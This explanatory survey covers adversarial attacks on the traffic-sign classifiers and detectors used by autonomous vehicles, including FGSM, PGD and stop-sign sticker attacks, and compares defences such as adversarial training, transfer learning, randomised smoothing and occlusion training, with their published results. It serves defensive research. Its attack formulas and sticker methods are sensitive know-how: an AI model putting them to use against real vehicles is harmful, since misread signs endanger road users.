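# Adversarial training and transfer learning as defences for object classifiers in autonomous vehicles

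## How a vehicle recognises objects, how it is attacked and how the two defences work

An automated vehicle uses cameras to find and identify road signs, traffic lights, people and other vehicles. Neural networks do most of this work. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the correct label on many example images and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The best networks have matched human accuracy on photographs of road signs since 2011. But someone can deliberately alter an image of a stop sign so that a network labels it as a speed-limit sign, sometimes with changes too faint for anyone to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right.

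*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of why this happens and a method for producing the altered images with little computation. Research has since extended to many automated driving tasks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and trajectory prediction, among others.

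In adversarial training, the most direct defence, developers train the model on attacked images, generating new ones against it as it learns. Transfer learning reuses what a network learned on one task as the starting point for another. Engineers adopted it to save data and computing time rather than to stop attacks, so its value as a defence depends on whether the reused part of the network resists attack, either by chance or because someone trained it to.

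### From camera image to driving decision

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) divides a vehicle's software into perception, localisation and mapping, path planning, actuation and control. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar into a description of the surroundings, which the later stages use. If that description shows a 45 mph limit where the street has a stop sign, the car may plan to drive through unless it has an independent check, such as a map of known signs.

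*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes sign recognition as a chain of detection, classification and tracking. Detection searches the whole camera frame and draws boxes round likely signs. Classification assigns a label to the contents of each box. Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame, so the software can combine many readings of one sign as the car approaches. A single misread frame may therefore do little harm, and an attacker who wants to change the car's behaviour has to disrupt recognition in a good share of the frames captured during the approach.

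A classifier takes an image filled almost entirely by a sign and returns a label, whereas a detector takes a whole scene and returns a box and a label for each object it finds. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, stressed that this difference matters because a camera on the road captures whole scenes, not cropped signs. They worked with two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). Faster R-CNN proposes boxes likely to contain objects and then classifies each one. YOLO lays a grid over the image and predicts boxes and labels for each cell using features from much of the image, so pixels outside a box can influence its label.

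Classifiers and detectors are also scored differently. A classifier is scored on the share of images it labels correctly, which is called clean accuracy when the images are unattacked. A detector must also put the box in the right place. Placement is usually measured by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. A common rule accepts anything from 0.5 up, so a detector can pass with boxes that are visibly off-centre. Average precision then combines how well the detector finds objects, names them and avoids false alarms into one score from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1).

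Loose bounding boxes make attacks harder, because a pattern that fools a classifier when the sign fills a tight crop may fail when the box shifts to one side.

### The German and American sign collections

Research on sign classifiers often uses two public image sets. One is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which holds 51,840 images in 43 classes. Stallkamp and colleagues cropped the images from about ten hours of video they recorded by day on German roads in March, October and November 2010. Each image shows one sign with a border of about 10%, and the images range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB Dataset*.

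A car passing a sign films it many times, and the group kept 30 images of each of more than 1,700 physical signs. All the images of a given sign went into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a network could do well on the test just because its training data contained near-copies of the test images.

In the 2011 competition, a committee of networks labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human subject and 98.84% for the average one. The test used daytime images of German signs that had already been located. Even without an attacker, reflections and graffiti that covered part of a sign caused a few of the committee's errors. For the harder task of finding signs in a scene, the institute built a separate collection, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, with 900 images containing zero to six signs each.

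The American counterpart is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 7,855 annotations of 47 types of US sign on 6,610 video frames. The frames come from different cameras, some in colour and some in grey, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. The annotations include each sign's position in the frame, so the dataset can also be used for detection, but researchers who study classifiers crop the signs out. They also tend to drop types with too few examples to learn from, so a result "on LISA" may cover 17 types instead of 47.

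### What an attacker may change and know

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A digital attack alters the image after the camera has taken it. It usually adds bounded pixel noise, which can change every number in the image, but none by more than a small limit called epsilon ($\varepsilon$). If brightness values run from 0 to 255 and epsilon is 8, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. On a real car, the attacker would need access to the vehicle's electronics. A physical attack alters the object in front of the camera, most often with an adversarial patch, a visible, optimised sticker that covers a small part of the object. The changes inside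 the patch can be as large as the printer allows.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) set three conditions for a physical attack: it must be feasible on the real object, arouse little suspicion, and cause a good network to fail. Stickers on a stop sign pass for vandalism, whereas a printed poster over the whole sign looks odd. Wu and colleagues pasted the stickers into digital images and left out the printing and the change of viewpoint. This practice is common, and it makes the attack easier than it would be on a real street.

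A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The attack success rate is the share of images or frames in which the attack achieves its aim, so the same sticker can have quite different targeted and untargeted success rates.

A white-box attacker knows the network's design and all its weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, but may still be able to send in images and read the scores or labels that come back. An attacker who cannot do this can build the attack against another network and hope that it also works on the real one. This success across models is called attack transfer and is unrelated to transfer learning. Khan and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who knows the network but not the defence around it, and reserve "white-box" for someone who knows both. Other authors use "white-box"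 for knowledge of the network alone, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the attacker knew of the defence.

The designer of an adaptive attack knows the defence and builds the attack to get round it. For example, if a defence crops each image at random before classifying it, a stock attack computed for the uncropped image may fail, which makes the defence look strong. An adaptive attacker would compute a change to the image that works on average over many random crops. Until someone has tried this, the defence's measured robustness is an upper estimate. Yan and Yin class the Carlini and Wagner attack as adaptive, but a ready-made attack is adaptive only against the defences it was designed to beat, so running it unchanged against a new defence is not an adaptive test.

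### One-step and many-step attacks

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. An attacker uses the same mathematics in the other direction, holding the weights fixed and changing the image so that the loss rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, gives for each pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

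$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The sign function discards the steepness and keeps the direction, so almost every value moves up or down by the full epsilon.

A small calculation makes the effect plain. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, three per pixel, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "stop". Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let epsilon be 8/255, about 0.03, which most people would not notice. The attacker lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so that every change pulls the score the same way:

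$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

No single value shifts the score by more than about 0.0003. A score of 0.5, which the standard logistic formula converts to a 62% probability of "stop", would fall to −0.46, or 39%. In general, the shift is epsilon times the average size of a weight times the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image. At 64 by 64 pixels, with weights of the same size, it would be four times as large.

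Random noise of the same strength does far less, because about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down. In the example, the typical net shift is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the attacker's. So training on random noise teaches a network little about attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, their networks still misread 86% to 90% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images.

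Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same calculation to explain their failures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its FGSM version fall in different linear regions of the network, with more changes of region along the FGSM direction than along a random one. So the calculation shows how tiny changes can add up, but it simplifies what happens inside a real classifier.

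If the network bends along the way, the attacker does better to take short steps and work out the direction again after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

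where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ the projection, which moves any value that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted one. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a value that keeps moving one way reaches the limit after four steps, and projection holds it there. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That is evidence and not proof, but PGD has kept its place as the standard test, and Yan and Yin still treated it as such in 2025.

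### The stop-sign stickers

Pixel-by-pixel noise does not survive the trip from a printed sign to a moving camera. The camera may not register faint changes, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker has no control over the background. Distance and angle change all the time. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the attack itself. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for one pattern that works on average over many views of the sign:

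$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

The pattern is $\delta$, and the mask $M$ confines it to chosen patches of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small. The second, a non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot match. The last term averages the loss for the attacker's target label $y^{*}$, here "Speed Limit 45", over images $x_i$ of the sign. These include photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as copies with the crop and brightness artificially changed. The function $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image. The attacker minimises this loss because the aim is a particular wrong label, whereas FGSM increases the loss for the correct label.

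To decide where to put the stickers, the group first optimised the pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed a mask there, shaped it to resemble graffiti or abstract art, and ran the optimisation again.

They attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on the 17 most common LISA signs, had 91% accuracy on clean images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German set with its stop signs replaced by American ones, had 95.7%. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it on a straight road, from about 250 feet away and at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame. The rates below are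 for targeted attacks on a stop sign.

| Classifier | Change to the sign | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-like stickers | 66.7% | no result given |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract-art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract-art stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

With 15 positions, each photograph accounts for almost seven percentage points. The graffiti stickers failed to produce the target label at five positions, four of them at 5 feet, the closest distance. Some of the successful attacks were narrow. At one position, the art stickers produced "Speed Limit 45" with a confidence of 0.37, against 0.31 for "Stop". The classifier recognised a clean stop sign in every one of these tests, so the stickers caused the errors, not the viewing conditions.

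The group had full access to both networks. They justified this by arguing that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and that defences need testing against strong opponents. A more serious limitation is that they cropped every image by hand before classifying it. When they repeated the art-sticker test with partly random crops, the targeted success rate fell to an average of 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The share of images with any wrong label stayed at 90% and 100% respectively, and any wrong label on a stop sign is dangerous.

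Lu and colleagues ran the published pictures and videos of the attacked signs through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detected the stop signs about as well as unaltered ones. They attributed the attack's earlier success against a classifier to the tight crops, which remove most of the effect of distance and angle, and to the 32 by 32 pixel input. They also doubted that any physical pattern could fool a detector, but claimed only that there was no evidence of one at the time.

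Within months, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), by the sticker group, also described detectors as harder to fool because they process the whole image and its context, but reported a pattern that fooled YOLO. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), two rectangular stickers kept YOLO v2 from detecting a stop sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Lu and colleagues were right that the classifier stickers did not carry over to detectors, but they were too optimistic about detectors in general, because stickers optimised against a detector did fool it. None of these results shows how a commercial car would respond.

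### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a search for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of every image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. In practice, training alternates between them:

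1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to find a change within the limit that raises the loss.
3. Keep the correct labels, compute the loss on the attacked images, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the attacked images and repeat with the next batch, attacking the network as it now stands.

The last step distinguishes this method from adding a fixed batch of attacked images to the training data. Images that fooled the model earlier in training may no longer fool it after its weights change, and it may have developed new weaknesses.

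Adversarial training also takes more computation, because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image when they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and updating the weights needs one more pair of passes. The work per image is therefore roughly eight times that of ordinary training. For GTSRB, which has about 39,000 training images, one round through the data would take more than 310,000 pairs of passes instead of about 39,000.

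Training on a simpler attack than PGD saves compute but is risky. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, which took a fraction of the compute. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with a large epsilon, a network can learn the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD. They also found that some small networks assigned the same label to every image when trained with PGD, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

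On CIFAR-10, their large network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, was 45.8% against 20-step PGD at an epsilon of 8. Robust accuracy also depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Against seven-step PGD, it was 50.0% when the attacker had the network's weights and 64.2% when the attacker worked from a separately trained copy. When that copy had been trained only on clean images, it was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% without an attack. Testing a defence only with attacks transferred from another network can therefore make it look far more robust than it is.

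If the inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum, so adversarial training provides measured resistance rather than proof of robustness. Even a proof would cover only changes in the set $S$. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside any set that allows only small changes to each pixel.

### Forms of transfer learning

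Large networks need many labelled images, and traffic-sign collections are fairly small, so developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection such as ImageNet. Its early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which appear in almost any photograph. Khan and colleagues, for instance, retrained two such public networks, Inception-V3 and ResNet-152, on LISA signs.

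The network can be viewed as two parts, $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, turns the image into a list of general features and is called the backbone in a detector. The second part, $h$, is called the head and turns the features into labels. The developer replaces the old head, which output labels for the old classes, with a new one that has an output for each road sign.

With frozen features, the developer leaves $g$ unchanged and trains only the new head. If $g$ supplies 2,000 features and there are 43 signs, a one-layer head has about 86,000 weights to learn, a small fraction of the network. Fine-tuning is further training on the new task that usually changes the weights of $g$ too, in small steps to avoid undoing the earlier learning. One compromise is to freeze the early layers and tune the rest.

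The first stage, pre-training, also has two forms. Ordinary pre-training uses clean images, while adversarial pre-training solves the min-max problem on the general collection. The adversarial form takes heavy computation, but it only has to be done once because others can reuse the result. Fine-tuning can likewise use clean or attacked images, so describing a network only as "pre-trained" doesn't specify which kind of images either stage used.

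Ordinary pre-training is unlikely to protect a classifier. Its loss does not penalise features that change greatly when the pixels change slightly, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that pre-training did not significantly reduce vulnerability. Adversarial pre-training is more likely to help. If the features hardly change under attack and the developer freezes them, the new head receives nearly the same input for a clean image and an attacked one. Even then, a head with large weights can magnify the small difference that remains. Fine-tuning on clean images is riskier because its loss has no term to preserve the resistance, which can be lost as the weights change.

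If a developer starts from a public network, an attacker who guesses which one can download it and build an attack against it, hoping the attack will also work on the finished sign classifier.

### Overfitting, underfitting and distribution shift

A defended network can do badly on new images for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Comparing the loss on the training images with the loss on test images, which the network has never processed, shows which reason applies.

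| Condition | Training loss | Test loss, same kind of images | Test loss, changed kind of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | High | High | High |
| Overfitting | Low | Clearly higher than in training | Usually high |
| Distribution shift | Low | Low | High |

A network that underfits has not learned its training set. The network may be too small, the training too short or the task too hard. A network that overfits has learned patterns in the training images that do not hold for other images. As training continues, its training loss keeps falling while its test loss levels off or rises. Distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use, and more training on the original images does not correct it. An example is a network trained on images of sunny German streets that then has to classify American signs at night.

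With adversarial training, each of these losses has a clean and an attacked version. A network may fit clean images well but underfit attacked ones. The small networks that gave every image the same label underfitted both, which is consistent with a warning from Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial training makes existing underfitting worse. A network can also overfit on attacked images alone, with robust accuracy still rising on the training images but falling on new ones. This is called robust overfitting.

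The network that was trained on FGSM images and then failed against PGD is a less obvious case. Mądry and colleagues described it as overfitting to the attack. In the table's terms it is closer to distribution shift, because the attack changed between training and test, and the loss could be low even on new FGSM images. The network needed a stronger attack during training, since more photographs of the same signs would not have helped.

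## Classifiers trained on pixel noise and tested on stop-sign stickers

Early work on robust sign classifiers used digital noise for both training and testing. In *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017), Aung, Fadila and colleagues attacked a GTSRB classifier with adversarial images computed on a second network, which cut its accuracy from 98.8% to 50.9%. They raised it to 91.5% by training on such images and using defensive distillation, which makes a network's outputs less confident.

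In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained to resist pixel noise could also resist stickers, and found that they mostly could not.

### The test on 40 stop signs

They chose the 16 LISA sign types with the best images, which gave them 3,509 training images and 1,148 validation images, and resized each image to 32 by 32 pixels. Their network followed the small LISA-CNN design of Eykholt and colleagues. It has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a final layer that turns the results into labels. After ordinary training, it labelled 98.7% of the validation images correctly. For the attack test, they took 40 stop signs from the validation set, all of which the network recognised when unaltered.

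The simulated stickers were small rectangles in the same layout that Eykholt and colleagues used on real signs. Wu and colleagues filled them with random noise and adjusted the contents step by step to raise the loss, counting any wrong label as a success. Ten steps of this attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 42.5%, and 1,000 steps to 25%.

The first defence was adversarial training with seven-step PGD. It worked with noise limits of 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, but at 16 the training made no progress. The researchers therefore also used a curriculum, training the network at a limit of 4 and then continuing at 8, 16 and 32. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, a 2021 paper that used German signs, reports the same failure at 16 and the same remedy. The network whose curriculum stopped at 16 did best against stickers, classifying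 57.5% of the stop signs correctly after 10 attack steps and 42.5% after 1,000. Most other versions did at best slightly better than the undefended network, and the one trained up to 32 classified only 65.6% of clean signs correctly.

The second defence, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on random noise does little by itself, but smoothing also uses noise at prediction time. If the majority is clear enough, smoothing can provide a mathematical guarantee that no change to the original image up to a certain overall size will alter the returned label. This size is usually measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

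Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, tried three noise strengths, and averaged five runs because results varied. The weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25, did best against the stickers, with 70% robust accuracy after 10 attack steps and 62.5% after 1,000. That is well above the accuracy with PGD training, but after 1,000 steps the attack still caused errors on more than a third of the stop signs.

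### A mismatched threat model

These failures have two possible explanations. Resistance to noise may be too hard for the networks to learn, in which case the defended networks should also fail against noise. Or the networks may have learned to resist noise, but this helps little against stickers.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the same networks with the kind of noise each defence was built for, using all 1,148 validation images. Against 20-step PGD with a limit of 8, the network from the best curriculum had 86.8% robust accuracy, compared with 24.7% for the undefended network. With a limit of 16, the figures were 54.0% and 5.1%. Smoothing also helped against the $\ell_2$ noise it was built for. At an $\ell_2$ size of 1, accuracy was 25.8% for the undefended network, 55.7% for the smoothed version that had done best against stickers, and 76.1% for a version smoothed with stronger noise.

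So the networks had learned to resist pixel noise, but this was the wrong threat model for stickers. The comparison is a little uneven, because the noise tests covered all sign types and the sticker tests covered only stop signs. But the undefended network had nearly the same accuracy under 1,000-step stickers (25%) as under noise with a limit of 8 (24.7%). PGD training raised accuracy by 17.5 points under the stickers and by 62 points under the noise.

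Some arithmetic shows how far a sticker lies from the training noise. A sticker of 7 by 7 pixels covers 49 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 147 of its 3,072 colour values. Noise with a limit of 16 can move each value by about 6% of the brightness range, whereas a sticker can move its values by up to the whole range. If values run from 0 to 1 and the sticker changes each of its 147 values by half the range, its $\ell_2$ size is

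$$\sqrt{147 \times 0.5^2} \approx 6.1$$

The largest $\ell_2$ attack in the experiments, of size 3, cut the accuracy of the best sticker-resistant smoothed network to 14.8%. That network did much better against stickers, even though a sticker can be a larger change in $\ell_2$ norm. The damage evidently depends on where the attacker can make the change as well as on its size, and the stickers had fixed positions.

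The two attacks also require different things of a classifier. To resist faint noise, it must not react strongly to small changes anywhere in the image. A sticker instead puts strongly misleading patterns in one region, so the classifier must recognise the sign from the remaining area. PGD training with a small perturbation limit never produces images with such a region, so it doesn't train the network to handle them.

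### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues kept adversarial training but changed the attack it uses. They noted that eyeglass frames, stickers and many other physical attacks cover part of the object, and that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep the covered area small. Their rectangular occlusion attack represents such attacks as a rectangle of fixed size that can have any contents and appear anywhere in the image. They named the training method defence against occlusion attacks (DOA).

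The most thorough version would run PGD inside the rectangle at every possible position and keep the worst result. With a 32 by 32 image and positions two pixels apart, there are up to 256 positions. Thirty PGD steps at each would take 7,680 forward and backward passes through the network for one training image. DOA saves most of this work by choosing the position first and the contents afterwards:

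1. Place a plain grey rectangle at each position in turn, compute the loss, and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Hold that position fixed and run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. Each value may move by half the brightness range, which is enough to take mid-grey to black or white.
3. Train the network on the altered image, as in PGD training.

The full search takes up to 256 forward passes and 30 PGD steps. A faster version first computes the gradient of the loss for the unaltered image and adds up the squared gradient values inside each candidate rectangle. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the highest totals. This is an approximation because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a grey rectangle is a large change.

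In both versions, the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst one for the finished pattern, as Li and Ji (2021) point out in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*. This seems to weaken the attack only slightly on road signs. With patches covering 5% of the image, the two-step attack with full search fooled an undefended sign classifier 89.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for Li and Ji's attack, which chooses position and pattern together.

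The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for the best version of each method. They trained the DOA networks with 7 by 7 rectangles and 30 PGD steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy, all 16 sign types | Stop signs, no attack | Stickers, 10 steps | Stickers, 100 steps | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| PGD, curriculum up to 16 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
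| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| DOA, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |
| DOA, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

The strongest evidence for the mismatch is that the same small network reached 42.5% after training on noise and 90.5% after training on rectangles, so it had the capacity to resist stickers. It had not simply memorised the test pattern, because the rectangle training used a single square placed wherever it did most harm, while the test stickers were groups of small rectangles in fixed places.

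The main text of the paper puts DOA's clean accuracy at about 95%, close to the undefended network's 98.7%. That figure fits the version trained with the faster search, which had about 85% robust accuracy. The full version had over 90% robust accuracy but 92.5% clean accuracy. The undefended network misclassified about 15 of the 1,148 clean signs, the faster version 48 and the full version 86. Since nearly all the signs a car passes are free of adversarial stickers, an almost sixfold rise in errors on clean signs is a serious drawback.

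### How firm the 90% figure is

In a test with 40 signs, each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error at an accuracy of 90% is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{40}} \approx 0.093$$

or about 9 points either way. Results such as 90.5% are not multiples of 2.5%, so they must be averages over several runs. Averaging evens out luck in the training and the attack but not in the choice of signs. The margin would be wider still if several of the 40 images show the same physical sign, which is likely in a collection taken from video.

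The 48-point lead over PGD training is far too large to be due to chance, but the 6.5-point gap between the two versions of DOA could be, because it amounts to two or three signs.

The reported accuracy of DOA is also probably higher than it would be on new signs, because Wu and colleagues picked the best of 16 versions using the same 40 signs on which they reported its accuracy. The versions combined two rectangle shapes, two search methods and four numbers of PGD steps. Against 1,000-step stickers, their robust accuracy ranged from 71% to 90.5%, with an average of 81.5%. The settings do not follow a clear pattern. With square rectangles and full search, 7 PGD steps gave 85%, 20 steps gave 79%, and 30 steps gave 90.5%. Still, even the worst version did better than the best smoothed network, so the advantage of DOA does not depend on picking the best setting.

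A test made up only of stop signs could also reward a network that had become more inclined to answer "stop" whenever part of a sign was covered, even if its recognition had not improved. Tests on other sign types are needed to rule this out, and the appendices contain one.

### Larger patches, faces and pixel noise

In that test, the attacker designs a single patch to produce one chosen label on any sign. Wu and colleagues optimised it on 15 images, one for each of the other sign types, and placed it at random positions and angles on the validation images. This attack is easier to withstand than stickers computed for a particular image, but it covers many more signs. The table shows the share of these images that each network still classified correctly. The DOA network is the one with the faster search and 30 PGD steps.

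| Training | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| PGD, curriculum up to 16 | 86.9% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.3% | 68.2% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 33.1% |
| DOA, faster search | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

DOA performed best at every patch size, so a preference for "stop" cannot explain its success. However, its lead over PGD training was small for patches covering 5% of the image, and its two versions ranked in the opposite order from the sticker test. With a 10% patch, the full-search version that did best against the stickers had 82.9% robust accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the faster version, so a developer who relied on the sticker test alone would have chosen the weaker version for this attack.

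The same group also ran the comparison on photographs of ten people's faces, using a much larger network. The main attack places adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of the image. Against strong attacks, robust accuracy was under 40% with PGD training and under 20% with smoothing, while DOA did far better. When Li and Ji ran the eyeglass attack for 300 steps, accuracy was 85.9% for DOA with full search, 36.6% for PGD training and zero for ordinary training.

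Against patches on faces, the older defences could make a network less accurate. With a patch covering 5% of the image, the undefended network was 80.7% accurate, the PGD-trained one 48.3% and the smoothed one 62.0%. DOA networks trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image withstood somewhat larger patches. One kept 97.2% accuracy with a 15% patch and 81.2% with a 20% patch, but fell to 24.2% with a 25% patch. The size of the rectangle used in training therefore roughly limits the size of patch the network can withstand.

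DOA never trains on pixel noise, so testing it on noise reverses the original problem. The next table compares results under both kinds of attack. The sticker column covers the 40 stop signs after 1,000 attack steps, and the noise columns cover all the validation signs under 20-step PGD. The DOA networks here were trained with 50 PGD steps, so their sticker results differ slightly from those above.

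| Training | Stickers | Noise, limit 4 | Noise, limit 8 | Noise, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 61.6% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| PGD, curriculum up to 16 | 42.5% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| DOA, faster search | 81.5% | 79.5% | 46.9% | 6.7% |
| DOA, full search | 88.5% | 77.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% |

DOA gave sign classifiers some protection against pixel noise at the lower limits and almost none at a limit of 16. It gave face classifiers none, with zero accuracy at a limit of 8. Wu and colleagues considered such noise outside their threat model, which is reasonable for physical attacks, but DOA would do little to stop a digital one.

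### From simulated stickers to real ones

Simulated stickers are easier for the attacker than printed ones, so Wu and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound on real robustness. This reasoning covers only the attacker's side of the problem. Blur, glare and a steep camera angle also make recognition harder by removing some of the detail a classifier needs from the uncovered part of a sign, and DOA was trained on ordinary crops with rectangles added.

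Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, warned against relying on simulations. In their experience, defences behaved very differently on photographs of stickered signs than on digital imitations, which lack the effects of curved surfaces, focus blur and sensor noise. They bought six American road signs, applied black and white stickers using Eykholt and colleagues' method, and photographed 90 attacked versions from the front. LISA-CNN misclassified all 90, although it had recognised every unaltered sign. They did not test DOA, so its accuracy on photographed stickers could be higher or lower than the 90% measured on simulated ones.

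All the attacks that DOA resisted well also cover part of the object. Wu and colleagues tried masks shaped like a large triangle, a heart, and a group of triangles and a circle, and DOA resisted these too. So the defence does not depend on the attacker using rectangles, but these tests provide no evidence about attacks that leave the sign uncovered, such as a change in its lighting.

### Later tests of the defence

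Li and Ji repeated the sticker test with the same 16 sign types and 40 stop signs. Against 1,000-step stickers, DOA scored 90.8% with full search and 82.8% with the faster search, close to the original results. But their pixel-noise results for the DOA networks match the earlier ones to the first decimal, so Li and Ji probably reused either the numbers or the trained networks, which makes the repeat a weak independent check.

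Their own method trains a second network to choose the patch's position and pattern together, while the classifier learns to resist it. The classifier reached 94.6% accuracy under the sticker attack and 98.5% on clean images, which suggests that the drop in clean accuracy under DOA is avoidable. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better patches, because they trained for 5,000 passes through the sign data, while DOA used five. They also reported 90.3% accuracy under pixel noise with a limit of 16, but that attack used steps of 20, larger than the limit, and such a coarse search may miss changes that would have fooled the network.

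Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), two of whom had helped to develop DOA, put it through a harder test in *FACESEC*. They retrained five face recognition networks with DOA and attacked them with eyeglass frames, with stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and with face masks printed with a grid of coloured squares. The mask attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. The exception was FaceNet, where DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against the frames and stickers. On VGGFace, DOA was much more effective against the frames and stickers than against the masks.

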